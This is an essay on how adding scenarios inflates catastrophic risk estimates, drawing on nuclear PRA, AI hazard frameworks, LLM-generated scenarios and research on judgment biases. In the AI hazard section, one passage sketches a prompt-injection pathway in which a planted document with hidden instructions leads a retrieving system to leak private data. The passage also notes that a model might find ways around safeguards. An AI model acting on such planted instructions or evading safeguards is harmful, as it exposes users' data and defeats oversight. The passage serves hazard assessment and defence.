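# Scenario inflation in catastrophic risk analysis: do added extreme scenarios make estimates for AI and other technologies less useful?

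## Scenarios, probabilities and what makes a risk estimate useful

Catastrophic risk analysis tries to estimate how likely a technology is to cause very large harm, and how large that harm could be. Its main tool is the scenario, a described sequence of events that leads from a cause to a harm. Analysts rely on scenarios most when experiments are impossible. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) recounts how the nuclear industry pioneered the method now usually called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list accident sequences, assign each a frequency and a consequence, and combine them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the method to general-purpose AI systems, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still calls risk modelling for the most advanced systems "nascent".

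Lists of scenarios tend to grow because an analyst who looks harder finds more ways for a thing to go wrong, and the later finds are often more extreme. Some of this growth reflects new knowledge, but some may result only from looking harder. "Scenario inflation" appears to have no settled technical use. Here it means an increase in the number or severity of scenarios that raises a risk estimate, or its worst case, without new evidence. Telling inflation from discovery requires a fairly exact idea of what a risk estimate is.

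### Risk as a list

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Answering all three for one scenario gives a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage, such as deaths or money. The risk is the set of all these triplets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on the same definition for AI.

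In an invented example, analysts for a chemical store near a town list four scenarios in order of severity.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance × deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leak, stopped on site | 0.0200 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.0250 |
| Fire in one tank | 0.0040 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.0050 |
| Explosion | 0.0009 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.0010 |
| Toxic cloud over the town | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.0001 |

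The fourth column multiplies the probability of each outcome by its harm, and its total is the expected loss, 0.185 deaths a year. The last column adds the probabilities upwards from the bottom row, and it forms a falling curve when plotted against the number of deaths. In any year, the store has a 1 in 40 chance of killing someone, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing fifty or more, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand. Both sums assume that the scenarios do not overlap, because overlapping scenarios would count some accidents twice.

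Aven (2010) lists expected loss among several rival definitions of risk, alongside the triplet. Kaplan and Garrick thought the expected-loss definition misleading. The leak and the fire have the same expected loss, 0.020, though they are different accidents. The toxic cloud accounts for 0.4 per cent of the chance of any accident but more than half of the total expected loss, and nobody could tell that from the total of 0.185 alone. Kaplan and Garrick therefore defined risk as the curve, not its average. They wanted a family of curves, because nobody knows the true frequency of an explosion and an honest analyst gives a range of frequencies with a degree of confidence in each.

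Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, suggested finding scenarios by starting from the plan, in which everything works, and looking for points where events could depart from it. An event tree starts from one such departure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each later step, according to whether the alarm sounds, the valve closes, and so on. A fault tree works backward from a bad end state to its possible causes, joining them by AND where all must occur together and by OR where any one is enough. If cooling fails only when the main pump AND the backup pump fail, and each fails independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Kaplan called the search for scenarios partly a science and largely an art. He also recommended a Russian technique in which the analyst asks how to make the system go wrong on purpose, instead of what could go wrong, and so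 treats the search as a problem of invention.

### The line for everything else

The table leaves out any scenario the analysts failed to think of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accident risk, had argued that a finite list cannot cover infinite possibilities, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has listed. The completeness problem is that no one can prove a list includes everything important.

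Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and gave two replies. The first was that every alternative to building reactors also has an incomplete list of scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one option over another. This is logically correct, but it doesn't fully answer the worry, because a new technology may well have more missing from its list than an old one with a century of accidents behind it.

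Kaplan and Garrick's second reply was to add a residual category, scenario N+1, which holds the probability of everything not otherwise on the list. TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes this as a common device. It turns the question "what about the things you haven't thought of?" into one of how probable those things are. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to estimate that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They pointed out that one piece of evidence is always available: no scenario in this category has happened yet, or it would already be listed separately.

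This evidence is weaker for rarer events. If an unlisted accident happens once in 100 plant-years on average, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 plant-years is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length almost rules out that frequency. If it happens once in 10,000 plant-years, the chance of the same clean record is about 90 per cent, and an analyst learns almost nothing from it. A clean record also provides little information about how bad the missing accident would be. At the chemical store, a residual probability of 1 in 10,000 a year would raise the expected loss from 0.185 to 0.190 deaths a year if the accident killed 50 people, and to 1.185 if it killed 10,000. The residual category makes the list logically complete, but for catastrophes it can also be the largest part of the estimate and the part with the least evidence behind it.

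### Häfele and the end of trial and error

The West German nuclear physicist Wolf Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, had approached the same gap from engineering. He argued that engineers can push the probability of failure below any given number by adding one safety device behind another, but can never reduce it to zero. They understand the laws of nature that govern a control rod well enough, but nobody can completely know the exact state of a particular rod in a particular reactor on a given day.

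Engineers have traditionally closed that gap by trial and error, building a device, watching it fail and building a better one. With reactors, the consequences of error are too serious for that. Engineers can test the parts separately, but combining them introduces new unknowns, so they want ever larger tests. Even the largest possible test shows only that one device worked at one time and place. Häfele gave the name "hypotheticality" to the domain below the level of the remaining risk, where arguments "necessarily and ultimately remain inconclusive".

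Häfele illustrated such an argument with radiation. Two American critics, Gofman and Tamplin, took the cancers seen at doses of about 50 rem or more (the rem is a unit of radiation dose) and scaled them down in proportion to the 0.17 rem a year that the rules then permitted. Multiplying by 200 million people gave about 4,000 additional cases. At the stricter limit of 0.005 rem, the same calculation gives 120. Häfele accepted the algebra but objected that no experiment can confirm or refute the effect at a ten-thousandth of the tested dose. Work on safeguards against the theft of nuclear material went further still. Officials ended up discussing whether someone might drill small holes through thick concrete walls to get uranium out, or prepare plutonium in a hidden basement room with no regard for the radiation.

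If no experiment can settle whether a scenario belongs on the list of imagined accidents, the analysis has no natural end point and must be stopped by something outside it. Häfele did not claim that the list must grow for ever, and he used the word "open-ended" only of safeguards, but he proposed two ways to limit the analysis. One was to compare the risk with natural hazards and with the risks of the alternatives. The other was formal debate between opponents, modelled on reactor licensing, where people have to take a position by a deadline.

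In 1975, as Goumri recounts in *Making the accident hypothetical*, French safety officials were considering accidents worse than those a reactor's design had to withstand. One manufacturer objected that this would always leave the list open, and another asked for a fixed list at the start. Their concern was understandable, since nobody can build to a specification that is never finished. Four years later, though, multiple failures of a kind that regulators had earlier set aside as not credible melted nearly half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Goumri reads "hypotheticality" as a way of playing down the danger so that the industry could expand. It may have served that purpose, but the argument itself favours neither side, because it implies that promoters cannot prove safety and opponents cannot prove danger.

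### Three kinds of growth

People who complain that a risk analysis has become excessive may mean that it includes more scenarios, that its worst case is more severe, or that its total risk estimate is higher. Each of these can happen without the others.

Suppose the chemical store's analysts replace "fire in one tank" with three lines, for lightning, welding and arson. If the three probabilities add up to the old 0.004, the estimated risk stays the same. It should, because every line in such a table is already a category of events. Kaplan and Garrick's own example, "pipe break", covers breaks of all sizes. But if the analysts give each cause a probability of 0.002 because each sounds plausible on its own, the probability of a fire rises to 0.006 and the expected loss to 0.195. This is scenario inflation, because no new fact supports the increase.

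When scenarios have no probabilities attached, the length of the list can come to serve as a forecast. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes how economic forecasters who don't state probabilities express declining optimism by adding bad scenarios or leaving out good ones, whereas those who do can keep the same list and change the probabilities.

An added scenario can make the worst case much worse while barely changing the expected loss. Suppose the store's list gains a scenario in which a cloud drifts as far as a city and kills 20,000 people, with a probability of one in 100 million a year. The worst case is now twenty times worse, but the expected loss has risen by only 0.0002 deaths a year. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst case, which is the most harmful scenario that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst credible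 case, which is the most harmful one that people find plausible. The worst credible case can move towards the worst case. Radkau (2013), in *GAU*, traces the history of the German abbreviation for "maximum credible accident", which first meant the worst accident a reactor could supposedly withstand. The media later invented the term "Super-GAU" for an accident beyond that. In 1961, the German scientist K. E. Zimen had warned the nuclear ministry that "credible" depends on subjective factors. Only the release of a reactor's entire radioactive contents had an objective definition, and by that standard hardly any inhabited place could have a reactor.

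Finally, the total can rise without a new scenario when analysts discover something about an existing one. If an inspector finds corroded valves and the analysts double the chance of a leak, the expected loss goes from 0.185 to 0.205.

Inflation differs from discovery in the evidence behind the change, whatever its size or direction. A longer list of scenarios counts as inflation only if it raises the total or worsens the worst case without new evidence. The residual category provides a practical check. When someone describes a scenario for the first time, its probability should normally be subtracted from the residual, which already included it. The total should rise only if the new scenario shows that the residual was assigned too low a probability or too mild an outcome. Many assessments have no residual category, so adding a scenario to them may correct an earlier omission.

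Evidence can come from reasoning about known facts as well as from new observations. An engineer who works out from existing drawings that one flood would disable both pumps has learned something about the plant, whereas an engineer who merely imagines that something might disable both pumps has not. Real cases fall between these two, and much of the argument over AI scenarios is about which of the two they resemble.

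### Four tests of a useful estimate

Kaplan and Garrick insisted that the purpose of risk analysis is to inform a decision. They held that no risk is acceptable on its own, and that people accept a risk only as part of an option whose costs and benefits they prefer to those of the other options. That purpose suggests four tests of whether a risk estimate is useful.

The probabilities should be coherent and calibrated. Coherent probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic: a part is never more probable than the whole, and the chances of all the exclusive outcomes, including "nothing happens", add up to one. Calibration means that events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Anyone can check coherence from the numbers alone, but checking calibration requires a record of outcomes, and for rare catastrophes there is hardly any. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable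 to inform policy* raises this problem for estimates of human extinction from AI, and argues that the event is so unlike anything in the past that no past frequency can support a number. Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view, that where data are lacking there is nothing to use but probability. Both can be right, because a number may accurately express a person's uncertainty even if a government has no way to check it.

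The result should also be stable when the list changes slightly. It stays stable when analysts split the tank fire into three causes, if they do it properly. But adding a single scenario with a one-in-a-million chance a year of killing a million people raises the expected loss from 0.185 to 1.185 deaths a year, while the curve barely moves except at its far end. An estimate can therefore be stable on one measure and unstable on another. The instability is worst when nobody can say whether the new scenario's probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

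A third test is whether the estimate helps distinguish better options from worse ones. If moving the store would cut the deaths from a toxic cloud from 1,000 to 100, the expected loss would fall from 0.185 to 0.095. The new site would still have the lower expected loss even if every probability in the table were ten times too high. Adding a scenario that causes the same harm at both sites does not change the difference between them. Inflation distorts the comparison when it affects the options unevenly, for example because analysts have studied one for years and the other for a week. Sometimes even perfect estimates will not rank two options. If one design has more small accidents and the other has more large ones, their curves cross, and the choice depends on how much worse people think a thousand deaths at once is than a thousand deaths one by one.

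Lastly, the estimate should not omit an event that would change the decision. Kaplan asked for the complete set of scenarios, "or at least all the important ones", and only the important ones can realistically be listed. Omitting a scenario does no harm if including it would leave the choice the same. This requirement conflicts with the demand for stability, because the easiest way to steady an estimate is to remove the rare and extreme scenarios. In the chemical store example, that would mean removing the toxic cloud, the only scenario that gives anyone a reason to move.

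## How the list of scenarios grows

A list of scenarios can grow even if no one thinks of a new accident, because analysts can split a known accident into more sequences by asking more questions about how it unfolds. In an event tree, each question is a branch point, and n yes-or-no questions give up to 2ⁿ sequences. Ten questions can produce 1,024 sequences, and twenty can produce more than a million. The actual number is usually smaller, because some answers make later questions irrelevant.

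### Splitting one fire

At the invented chemical store, a fire in one tank had a probability of 0.004 a year and killed five people. Suppose the analysts ask whether the alarm sounds and whether the sprinklers work. They think the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of fires. The sprinklers work in 80 per cent of the fires where the alarm sounds, but in only half of those where it fails, because the two systems share a power supply.

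| Alarm | Sprinklers | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | Work | 0.004 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00288 | 3 | 0.00864 |
| Sounds | Fail | 0.004 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.00072 | 8 | 0.00576 |
| Fails | Work | 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00020 | 8 | 0.00160 |
| Fails | Fail | 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00020 | 20 | 0.00400 |
| Total | | 0.00400 | | 0.02000 |

The four probabilities add up to the old 0.004, and the expected loss is still 0.020 deaths a year. This holds whenever the probabilities at each branch add up to one and the old death toll was the correct average of the new ones. The worst fire on the list now kills 20 people instead of five and has a twentieth of the original probability, but the old average already included it. Adding detail alone therefore tends to make the entries less likely and the worst of them more severe.

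Very small probabilities are also easy to get wrong, and rounding them up can cause scenario inflation by itself. If the probability of the same fire were divided evenly among 1,024 sequences, each sequence would have about one chance in 256,000 a year. If the lowest box on the analysts' form is one in 100,000, and they tick it for every sequence, the total comes to about 0.01, two and a half times the original figure.

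An event tree can look more complete than it is. Its sequences cover every combination of answers to the questions on it, but the completeness problem remains because the analysts can't deduce which questions they have missed. If water from the sprinklers reacts with the chemical in the next tank and the analysts never think of this, the probabilities of the sequences still add up to 0.004.

### From familiar accidents to adversaries

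Analysts tend to start with the accidents they know, which are mostly the common ones, and then add combinations. Thirty components have 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, so the second stage adds far more entries than the first, but it may not add much risk. If each component fails independently once in 100 demands, the expected number of single failures per demand is 0.30, compared with about 0.04 failed pairs and about 0.004 failed triples. Larger combinations therefore add less risk even as they lengthen the list. This pattern breaks down when one cause can disable several components at once, as the shared power supply could at the store.

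Multiplying failure rates also doesn't work when someone causes the failures on purpose. A saboteur who wants two pumps out of action does not wait for both to fail by chance, so the product of their failure rates does not measure the chance of an attack. Saboteurs can also study the defences and choose a route that the analysts left unguarded. Scenarios at this stage tend to be more extreme because the attacker chooses the harm, though a late search sometimes turns up an ordinary, common fault that everyone had overlooked.

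Analysts who start from accident records will probably also reach the worst events late, if at all. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), for example, describes a method that draws on voluntary reports to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System. These reports favour hazards that occurred, that someone noticed and that people survived, so they under-represent catastrophes.

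### Searching for AI hazards

The list of scenarios is unusually open-ended for general-purpose AI. Unlike a reactor, which has a definite set of pipes and pumps, a general-purpose model has no fixed task, and its users, its attackers and possibly the model itself can find new ways around the safeguards. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. They consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they propose a structured way of sampling the possibilities.

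Their search divides an AI system and its surroundings into four categories of "aspects":

- capabilities, such as planning or deductive reasoning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or computer security
- affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, where the harm finally falls, including individuals, society and the biosphere.

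These categories have four finer levels below them, the last of which is individual hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor also considers how the system could cause harm by doing something too well or by doing it badly. More thorough assessments then examine pairs of aspects. The number of combinations of three or more grows too quickly for a full search, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known or imagined threats.

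Assessors trace each pathway in two directions. Working forward, they might start with a system that adds outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system later retrieves it while answering a routine query, and private data goes to the wrong person. Working backward, they might start with mass manipulation of the public and ask what it would require, such as skill at modelling human psychology, and which aspects of the system could provide it. The backward search can reveal pathways that the forward search missed, but neither can establish that assessors have found them all.

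The method deliberately looks for severe harm early. Assessors give priority to the pathways that seem most dangerous, and a workbook supplies example scenarios at each level of severity, up to global catastrophe. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a disaster, but people who see an example catastrophe under every heading may feel obliged to write one for each. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn that assessors may anchor on the examples.

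The assessment has no fixed stopping point. The organisation chooses its depth in advance, and within each aspect the assessor decides when the sample is sufficient and records why. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend including an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk to cover risks that nobody has foreseen. Outsiders can use the written reasons to challenge the decision to stop, but two competent teams could still produce lists of very different lengths.

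The length of the list matters because the workbook reports the highest risk level in each group and overall, after rating each scenario from 0 to 9 according to its severity and likelihood. If the existing entries stay the same, adding a scenario can raise this maximum but cannot lower it. Splitting a scenario can lower it, because each part is less likely than the whole and may fall into a lower band. The reported maximum therefore depends partly on how long the assessors searched for scenarios and how finely they divided them. The workbook also reports the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, which may help readers notice these effects.

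### The same risk under several names

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks named in published frameworks, gives a rough measure of how fast the collective list is growing. Its *Repository Update* (2025) lists approximate figures for each version.

| Version | Frameworks added | Entries added | Entries per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
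| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The steps add up to about 1,870 entries, while the update puts the total at "over 1,700". The December 2025 version is the newest listed on the MIT AI Risk Repository's site. On either figure the count more than doubled in 16 months, but the last column suggests that much of this growth depends on how finely each framework's authors divide their subject. For example, the nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed twice as many entries as the thirteen before them.

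The update does not give the number of entries that describe the same risk in different words. The repository's classification suggests that many of them at least concern kinds of risk it already covered. The number of subdomains rose only from 23, in the edition that La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tested with workers in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, to 24 in the December 2025 version. This is weak evidence, because the subdomains are broad enough to hold many different hazards. When La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify risks from AI at work, more than half of the answers under the MIT scheme went into a single category for AI safety, failures and limitations.

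Some of the growth comes from distinct risks rather than repetition. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), even the most thorough framework in its review missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all of them. How much of the increase since 2024 comes from distinct risks is unknown, and the entry count alone is not enough to determine it.

### Scenarios written by language models

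Language models have made long lists of scenarios easy to produce. La Malfa and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and asked for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own line of work, and their ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but 2.96 for originality. A second language model rated the whole set, averaging 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality.

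Direct measurements of duplication are hard to find, but the scenarios clustered heavily. Two of the fifteen risk categories held 51.9 per cent of them, and 1,420 described a worker who stops questioning or checking what the agent produces. These aren't exact duplicates, since an accountant and a nurse would fail to check different things, but they add far fewer than 1,420 separate risks to an estimate of the overall risk.

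The less common categories were also the more extreme ones. The four smallest non-empty categories held only 154 scenarios in total, and the model labelled 38 to 68 per cent of each as critical, compared with 0 to 21 per cent of each of the four largest. This fits the idea that a search finds extreme events less often than ordinary ones, although the same model both wrote the scenarios and labelled their severity.

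Human reviewers accept most machine-written scenarios, at least after filtering. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 of 960 scenarios that a system had generated for testing AI agents. They checked whether the risk label was correct, whether the situation was realistic and whether the tools suited the task. They passed the scenario in 307 of 320 judgments (95.9 per cent). None of these criteria concerns how likely the event is, so a scenario can meet all of them and still be extremely improbable.

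The models are much worse at judging the risk than at writing the story. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard cases from the car industry. Engineers rate such hazards by severity, how often people are exposed to them and how well drivers can control them, then use a table to convert these ratings into a safety class. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on the safety class, on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. The models also did poorly on part of the story. Given worked examples, they identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the hazard arose.

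Some of the errors understated the danger. With worked examples alone, the models placed 14.9 per cent of the hazards that required special safety measures in the class that requires none. When the researchers also had them write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0 per cent. A model can therefore lengthen the list of hazards while understating the risk of some of them.

Automated checks on the list have limits too. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system for generating security threats, warns that a language model acting as judge can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the threats. The aviation study measured plausibility by similarity to past events. That is a reasonable way to catch nonsense, but it would also rate a realistic accident of a new kind as less plausible.

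### Testing whether a search is drying up

Analysts who can't prove that a list of scenarios is complete can still check whether further searching produces anything new. Ecologists face the same question when they count species. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on German ciphers. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

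Suppose a series of workshops produces 500 reports of possible accidents, many of them repeats, and 60 scenarios appear only once. The chance that the next report describes a new scenario is then about 60 / 500, or 12 per cent. This is because 60 of the 500 reports describe a scenario found in none of the other 499, so each of those 60 would have been new if it had arrived last.

A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new scenarios a longer search would find. If 500 reports had mentioned 60 scenarios once, 25 twice and 12 three times, another 100 reports should add about 11 new ones (0.2 × 60 − 0.04 × 25 + 0.008 × 12). *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this method works well up to a doubling of the number of observations, but can become unstable beyond that.

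Both calculations depend on what counts as the same scenario. If the analysts merge near-duplicates and only 20 of the remaining scenarios appeared once, the 12 per cent falls to 4 per cent, even though nobody has searched further. They should therefore settle the rule for merging before they count. The estimate also assumes that the reports are independent draws from one unchanging source. Experts who have read the same papers are not independent, and neither are repeated answers from one language model. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a procedure that makes a separate estimate for each expert. This would also suit a hazard search, because engineers may have run out of new ideas when security specialists still have many to report.

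Even under ideal sampling, the estimate is least reliable when very little seems to remain unseen. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably estimate the unseen share with small relative error, however large the sample, without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. If no scenario appears exactly once, Good–Turing puts the chance that the next one is new at zero, but it would be a mistake to take that literally.

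The 8,356 workplace scenarios show that a model's search can stop finding new categories even though it has missed one. The scenarios filled fourteen categories, the smallest of which held eight scenarios. Because no category appeared just once, the estimated chance of finding a new one was zero. But La Malfa and colleagues had also collected 233 real incidents and documented failures, which led them to add a fifteenth category, for geopolitical and security risks. None of the generated scenarios belonged to it.

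The Good–Turing estimate of 12 per cent is the chance that the next report will describe a new scenario. It does not measure how likely an unlisted accident is or how many people one would kill. The next 60 discoveries at the chemical store might all be minor variants of a valve leak. Or the workshops might stop producing new scenarios while the toxic cloud is still missing from the list, because everyone present assumed that the gas could not reach the town. Analysts can use the estimate to decide whether to keep asking the same people, but they cannot use it as the probability of the residual category.

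## How describing more scenarios changes the probabilities people give

Without accident records to count from, someone has to judge how likely each scenario is, and those judgments depend partly on how the analysts wrote the list. Splitting the tank fire at the invented chemical store into four sequences left its probability at 0.004, because the analysts were dividing a total they had already fixed. When people judge each sequence separately, without a fixed total, their estimates often add up to more. People also tend to underestimate the probability of whatever the list leaves out.

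### Causes missing from the list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many fell under each branch.

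*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results. A group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw "pruned" trees, each with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, so anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics. The last column below shows how much of the missing share moved to that category.

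| Participants | Branches removed | Share those branches had in the full tree | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 39.0% | 7.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 53.3% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 38.1% | 6.0% | 21.5% | 41% |

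People assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing share as the students who saw the same tree. The groups are too small for a precise comparison, however. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

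The answers in this experiment had to add up to 100, so it could show only how people divided the total. A second study asked about the total itself, and people who had seen a pruned tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people who had seen the full tree did. A list of causes can therefore make a risk look too small if it is short, or too large if it is long. The experiments show that the answers were inconsistent, but not which tree produced more accurate ones, because they didn't compare the answers with breakdown records.

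If people made the original estimate from a short list of scenarios, they probably gave too little probability to the residual category, which covers everything not on the list. When adding a scenario raises the estimate, some of the increase may therefore be a correction rather than inflation.

### Support for a description

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation of results like these. Most theories attach a probability to an event. Theirs attaches it to a description of the event, so "an accident" and "a fire, an explosion or some other accident" can receive different probabilities even though they cover exactly the same cases. Each description has a degree of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

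P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also assumes that the parts of A, named separately, attract at least as much total support as A does under a general name. Suppose someone gives "a serious accident at the store" a support of 1 and "no serious accident" a support of 9. The judged probability of an accident is 10 per cent. If analysts then name a fire, an explosion and a toxic cloud, and these attract support of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the total rises to 1.5 and the probability to 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14 per cent. If they instead listed ways the store could stay safe, and this raised the support for "no serious accident" from 9 to 12, the probability would fall from 10 per cent to about 8.

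The formula also explains why people's probabilities can be consistent for two outcomes but not for three. P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to one. But when people judge three exclusive outcomes separately, they compare each one with a vague "something else". If each outcome has a support of 1, and "something else" has a support of 1.5 instead of the 2 that the other two outcomes have together, each outcome gets a probability of 40 per cent and the three add up to 120 per cent.

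The effect was large in the car experiment. Students who saw the full tree attributed 46.8 per cent of failures to the starting, ignition, mischief and "other" branches and 53.3 per cent to the remaining three, a ratio of about 0.88. When the pruned tree merged those four branches into "all other problems", the shares were 14.0 and 85.7 per cent, a ratio of about 0.16. If support for the three visible branches stayed the same, merging the other four cut their support to less than a fifth of what it had been. But "all other problems" is a very vague label, and merging causes under a more informative one, such as "electrical faults", would probably reduce their support less.

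People underestimate the "all other" branch of a fault tree partly because they can't bring its causes to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation and two others: that people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they do not believe the story that comes with the tree. It found that the failure to recall causes was a broad threat to such estimates and that unclear categories added to the problem.

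Psychologists call this reliance on what comes easily to mind "availability". Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing a remote hazard may make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence indicates. They cite the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, in which scientists raised hypothetical dangers of newly created organisms and, in one observer's words, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". But availability can also make people complacent. Studies of flood plains found that residents treated the worst recent flood as roughly the largest possible, because they had trouble imagining one larger than any they had seen.

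### The pull towards equal shares

The number of items on a list can influence the probabilities people give, even if no item reminds them of anything new. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, give an example about next week's weather. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day tend to think of two cases, yes and no. People asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday tend to think of seven, one for each day. The event is the same, but answers lean towards one half with the first wording and one seventh with the second.

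The probabilities people give depend on how the possibilities are divided into non-overlapping events, an effect called partition dependence. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found it in one of the most popular ways of obtaining probabilities, which is to ask people for the probability of each event on a complete list of non-overlapping events. They think people typically start with equal probabilities for every event on the list and then adjust them too little.

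A simple way to represent the pull is as a weighted average of logarithms:

ln R = λ ln(nA / nB) + (1 − λ) ln k.

R is the odds that a person states for A against B. The list has nA branches for A and nB for B, and k is the odds the person would give from knowledge alone. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the list has no influence, to 1, where the person only counts branches.

Suppose an assessor's own odds of a catastrophe are 1 to 99, and λ is 0.3, chosen only for illustration. The list has one catastrophic branch and two benign ones. The first term is 0.3 × ln(1/2), or −0.208, and the second is 0.7 × ln(1/99), or −3.217. Their sum, −3.425, gives odds of 0.0326 and a probability of about 3.2 per cent. If the analysts split the catastrophe into four branches, the first term becomes 0.3 × ln(4/2), or +0.208, and the probability rises to about 4.7 per cent.

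| Catastrophic branches | Benign branches | Stated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 8 | 2.1% |

The rise from 3.2 to 4.7 per cent is scenario inflation. It disappears if the analysts also split each benign branch into four, and splitting only the benign branches lowers the estimate. People who compile hazard lists usually divide the ways things can go wrong as finely as they can, but leave "nothing happens" as one line or omit it. Even the 3.2 per cent in the first row is more than three times the assessor's own 1 per cent, because one branch in three is catastrophic.

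The strength of this pull in practice is less certain. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated Fox and Rottenstreich's work with 603 American participants. The study was a Registered Report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the data were collected. Ding and Feldman reported a mostly successful replication with weaker effects than the original, and described the effect as more dependent on context than they had expected. FORRT's replication database entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, records the outcome as mixed. The evidence is good enough to expect some pull towards equal shares, but not to correct everyone's estimates with a single value of λ.

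In the 1978 experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of a fault tree to be more important when it was presented as two branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Describing a scenario at length therefore probably distorts estimates less than listing each version of it separately.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The car experiments asked people to divide up an everyday problem, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports a study closer to professional forecasting. Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected predictions from experts on politics and economics, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. He placed them on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily.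 The foxes usually forecast better than the hedgehogs.

Some of these experts also took part in scenario exercises. Collins describes one in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When asked simply whether Canada would break up, the experts gave probabilities that added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then divided the possible futures by the separatist party's success at elections, the referendum result, the state of the economy and the level of acrimony, and asked for a probability for each combination. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09.

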